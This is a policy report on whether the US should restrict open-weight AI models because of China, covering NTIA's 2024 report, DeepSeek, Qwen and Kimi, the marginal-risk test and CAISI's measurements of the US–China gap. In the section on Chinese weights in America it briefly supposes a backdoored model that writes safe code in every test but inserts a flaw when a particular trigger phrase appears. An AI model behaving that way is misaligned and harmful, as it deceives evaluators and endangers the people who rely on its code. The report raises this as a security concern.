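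|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China does not depend on earlier US releases | Month 8 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| China depends on them | Month 8 | Month 18 | 8 months |
| China and the third country both depend on them | Month 14 | Month 18 | 14 months |
| China does not depend on them, and no third country releases a model | None | Month 12 | 12 months |
| China depends on them, and no third country releases a model | None | Month 18 | 18 months |

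To reach month 18, Washington would have had to restrict the earlier releases as well, and by 2024 it was too late for that.

The two sides disagreed about several of these inputs. Withers thought Chinese laboratories had gained a good deal from American releases, which would make China's own date later without them. The Center for Democracy & Technology saw less dependence and pointed to many foreign suppliers, which would make the third country's date earlier. They also valued a month of delay differently. Neither gave numbers, so NTIA could not work out from their comments how long a delay a restriction would cause.

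### DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi

The first strong test of these arguments came within a year, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips at a cost of about $5.6 million, based on rental prices and excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. It came four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, a far shorter lag than the three years in Meta's example.

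By then, DeepSeek relied little on Llama's weights. Its first language model had largely followed Llama's design, but it trained V3 from scratch with a substantially different architecture. It did use Llama for some smaller versions of R1, which it made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers.

DeepSeek relied much more on American hardware. Nvidia had designed the H800 chip for China to comply with the export rules of October 2022, and BIS restricted its export there a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore does not show that China could do without American chips. DeepSeek may also have learned from closed American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of distilling Claude. A ban on open American weights would not have stopped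 the chip sales or any distillation of closed models.

Alibaba also adapted Llama's architecture for its early Qwen models, but trained the weights itself. Other people then built on Qwen. Meinhardt and colleagues reported that in September 2025 it overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Commenters in 2024 had predicted that American restrictions would give China the market for open models. Chinese models took the lead in downloads without any such restriction, so the lead must have had other causes, such as the quality of the models and how often American companies chose to release theirs. A restriction might still have caused it to happen sooner.

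Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a design similar to that of DeepSeek's V3. By then Chinese laboratories could learn from good open models made in China. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026. The best closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were some months ahead. That comparison covers only publicly available models, and the leading American laboratories had stronger ones they had not released.

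CNAS suggested in 2024 that open models might fall further behind closed ones. A gap of some months is hard to reconcile with that, although each month of lag matters more when models are improving quickly. The gap could still widen if developers stop publishing their best work. Meta told NTIA that training a single model might soon cost more than $1 billion, and that releasing such a model might not make business sense. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights.

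The evidence up to December 2026 favours the claim that China would build its own models, if that includes models built with American chips and perhaps some distillation. It also strengthens the claim that China could download substitutes, since the best substitutes are now Chinese. The evidence does not prove that a restriction in 2023, when Llama's design was newer to Chinese laboratories, would have had no effect.

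### Chinese weights in America

Castro warned that Washington would have less influence if foreign companies built the leading open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example, because Moonshot, a company in Beijing, decided how much hacking ability to leave in a model that anyone could download. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

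In 2026 Washington began to consider limits on the use of Chinese weights in America. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter, appeared on 24 July, and OpenAI signed it later. Anthropic issued a separate statement. Nvidia, one of the letter's first signatories, benefits from open models from any country because the people who run them need chips.

In their 2024 comments, opponents of restrictions made much of the case for limiting Chinese models themselves. Meta warned about censorship, and the Software & Information Industry Association warned about built-in vulnerabilities. Trivedi and Meysenburg said that Beijing feared hidden attacks in American code, and American agencies have the same reason to be careful with Chinese weights. A model could write safe code in every test but insert a flaw when it encounters a particular phrase. Testers would struggle to find this without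 knowing the phrase. Companies could also come to depend on Qwen or Kimi, then be unable to get the new weights if the next version is closed.

Some of these dangers are smaller for weights than for a Chinese app. An American company that runs Kimi on its own machines does not have to send data to China, and it can fine-tune the model to answer questions that Chinese censors would forbid. It also keeps its copy if Moonshot stops publishing weights.

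The futility argument only partly applies to limits on American use of Chinese weights. The US government could not remove the weights from the internet or stop a determined individual from downloading them, but it could tell federal agencies, contractors and large cloud companies not to use them, and most would obey. Such a limit could protect sensitive American systems without denying China anything. It would also take cheap, capable models away from American start-ups and researchers while their foreign competitors kept using them, which is close to the harm that Castro and Meta predicted from restricting American weights.

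Congress had not decided who may block a dangerous model. Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI would give the government that power, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

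## What NTIA's July 2024 report decided

On 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the US government leave open weights unrestricted "at this time". NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were appropriate or to rule them out for the future. It wanted the government to watch for growing risks and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model.

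In its press release, NTIA (2024) put more emphasis on openness. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "embracing openness", while Davidson called for "more active monitoring of risks". In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) applied the recommendation to "currently available systems", so it made no promise about the next generation.

Opponents of restrictions got most of what they wanted. Databricks, a data and AI company, had told NTIA that the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level", and the government would continue to allow them for the time being. The Center for AI Policy had wanted the government to stop the weights of high-risk models from spreading, but the report instead set out a plan to look for evidence.

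Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, a week before the report appeared. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the time that closing American models would not keep them from adversaries, because adversaries could steal the weights.

### What NTIA accepted from each side

NTIA accepted most of the adversary-access argument. It said companies in a country of concern could download an American model instead of paying to train one, and spend the savings on better products or marketing. A government that would have subsidised the training could spend the money on educating engineers instead. NTIA also cited Withers for the point that developers could study the model's design.

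NTIA listed military uses including target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. An open model suits such work because it is cheap and runs on local hardware, even where network connections are poor. NTIA thought countries of concern might improve their military and intelligence capabilities "perhaps substantially". They could also get strong models without buying as many chips, which would undercut chip export controls.

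NTIA supported this by claiming that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad. That is a weak comparison for China, because a laboratory there would use the best Chinese model, not a typical foreign one. NTIA also acknowledged that nobody knew how much open models added to military research overall, or how much American ones helped countries of concern. It also did not know how a country's gains from using open models compared with the value of doing its own research.

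The report also accepted much of the opposing case. It said restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries and might strengthen America's adversaries. If other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, NTIA wrote, the risks would "persist regardless of U.S. policy". That claim is too weak to support the argument that restrictions would be futile, because a restriction could still delay the risks by, for example, a year. NTIA did not estimate how long a restriction would delay China.

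NTIA also saw a diplomatic benefit in open release. Developing countries with access to American open models might use fewer models from countries of concern, and the United States would have more say over international norms. NTIA noted that restricting only a few classes of model would do less harm than broad restrictions.

### The test for marginal risk

To decide which risks and benefits to count, NTIA set three conditions:

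1. The risk or benefit is greater when a dual-use foundation model has widely available weights than when it is closed.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, or for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above what people can already do with released weights.

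The comparison with released weights matters most for China. NTIA included it because nobody can take back weights once they have spread, so a restriction works best on models that are still private. But NTIA did not limit the comparison to American weights, so a foreign release can weaken the case for an American restriction.

Suppose an American company plans to release an open model that solves 60 percent of the tasks on a hacking test, and the best existing open model solves 40 percent. If a Chinese laboratory then releases an open model that solves 55 percent, the American release would raise the best open score by 5 percentage points instead of 20. The American model is as dangerous as before, but blocking it would achieve much less. The diplomatic benefit of releasing it may also have grown, because developers abroad have a good Chinese alternative.

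NTIA's comparison, however, leaves out closed Chinese models, which matter when measuring what China gains. A Chinese company can use its own unreleased model, and the government may be able to use it too. If that model is nearly as good as the planned American release, China gains little from the release, even if no comparable weights are public.

Excluding small models causes a different problem. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Yet only the larger model met the executive order's definition. As small models improve, they will match more of what a dual-use model can do, and fewer risks will count under the test. But NTIA added that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to release another.

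Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when it would be too late.

### Collecting evidence and acting on it

NTIA proposed studying closed models, since open ones would probably reach the same abilities "within months or years". It wanted the government to encourage audits of the leading closed models and to require them where the government had the authority. The government would also fund research and keep a list of possible risks. Each risk would have indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

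Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. NTIA warned them against relying on parameter counts or the computing power used in training, and listed other factors to consider, including the training data, how many people use a model and how well it performs on particular tasks. It said they should intervene only when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The strictest option was to stop a company from offering a model to the public at all, even through an API. Officials could also forbid the company to publish the weights but let it sell access, or leave the model unrestricted and control something else, such as the materials for a weapon. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

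NTIA also wrote that restrictions on weights would depend "in significant part on international alignment". China might have its own reasons to agree to a common limit aimed at biological weapons, but it has no reason to join an effort to keep itself behind. For such an effort, Washington would need the agreement of other countries whose developers release strong models, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies could still release theirs.

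NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in January and in an open-weight one in September, the government has eight months to notice it, decide what to do and put a rule into effect.

Commenters disagreed about the length of this period. The Center for AI Policy compared benchmark scores and estimated about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company that applies AI to clinical trials, estimated that open models were six months to a year behind OpenAI's. Stability AI, which releases open models, said an open model once took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight months and Falcon-180B exceeded it after about ten. Meta, as before, declined to generalise. EleutherAI also thought the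 lag was hard to predict, because open developers depend on funding that a few rich backers can withdraw.

Stability AI's figures make open models look closer to the frontier than they were. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 before either Llama 2 or Falcon-180B came out, so the open models had caught up with a model OpenAI had already surpassed. The difference between the estimates also matters in practice because BIS took a year to revise its chip rules after October 2022. At that speed, it could finish a rule within the period the Center for AI Policy estimated, but probably not within Unlearn.AI's shorter one.

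None of NTIA's proposed indicators measures the gap between the United States and China. The runway is not a substitute, because it does not show who is closing the gap between open and closed models. A restriction on American weights would lengthen the runway if Meta is closing that gap, but would lengthen it much less if DeepSeek is.

NTIA's one worked example, in the appendix, concerns a malicious person inside the United States who uses a model to build a weapon. Its two indicators are how much training the person needs and how hard the materials are to buy. In the example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could succeed with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. A version for China could have compared a planned American release with the best Chinese model, with controls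 on chips replacing controls on materials. NTIA offered the template only as an illustration and left real cases to specialists.

### The Diffusion Rule and the Action Plan

The government next took up the question in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. For the first time, American companies would have needed licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS exempted published weights because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, using the weights people could already download as the baseline, as NTIA's test did.

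The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. This didn't affect open weights, which the rule had not restricted. Executive Order 14110, under which NTIA had written its report, had already been revoked, but the report's recommendations were never binding.

In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which favoured openness more strongly than NTIA had. It said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and called for leading American ones "founded on American values". Developers would still choose whether to release their models openly. The plan proposed to help start-ups and academics get computing power, and told NTIA to bring companies together to encourage smaller businesses to use open models. It justified government support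 with an argument the futility camp had long made, that China would fill any gap the Americans left.

### Measuring the gap with China

Part of the monitoring took place. NTIA had expected the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute to test leading models. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. CAISI released its first evaluation in September, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

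By May 2026, CAISI was expressing the gap in months, which NTIA's indicators would not have done. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It assumes that the probability of model *i* solving task *j* is

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = σ(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *δ<sub>j</sub>*)

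where *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability, *δ<sub>j</sub>* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, converts ability into a score and plots the scores by release date. The lag is the time since American models reached the same score.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

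DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI (2026) traced the difference to the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, and public test questions can end up in training data. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its figure more credible, even though CAISI belongs to a department that wants to show an American lead.

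Later estimates of the gap were mostly lower. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it performed much like an Anthropic model that was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Mozilla report put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, however, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the gap could reach nine months.

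The British figure measures NTIA's runway, meaning how far open models trail closed ones, while CAISI's measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. The two figures have become similar because the best open models are now Chinese. Neither shows how much an American release helps China, since Chinese models already reflect whatever their developers learned from American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report that November, attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the gap would have been wider without those capabilities.

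CAISI's results can still show how NTIA's test applies to particular models. In December 2025, CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Kimi solved 56 percent of the tasks on a software engineering benchmark, and gpt-oss solved 43 percent. On one set of hacking exercises, gpt-oss scored about 50 percent and Kimi about 40 percent. Once Kimi's weights were public, another American release at the level of gpt-oss would have added little for a Chinese software developer. It could still have helped a hacker if gpt-oss had not already been free to download.

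The weights of the strongest closed American models would have added far more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The most capable models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, although it outperformed the best earlier open model on the test overall. If an American company had published one of those leading models, China and everyone else would have gained an ability that no open-weight model had shown on the test.

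These evaluations supplied the kind of evidence NTIA wanted, but they set no threshold at which the government should restrict an American release. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither government could stop the release. In the assessment, the model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.
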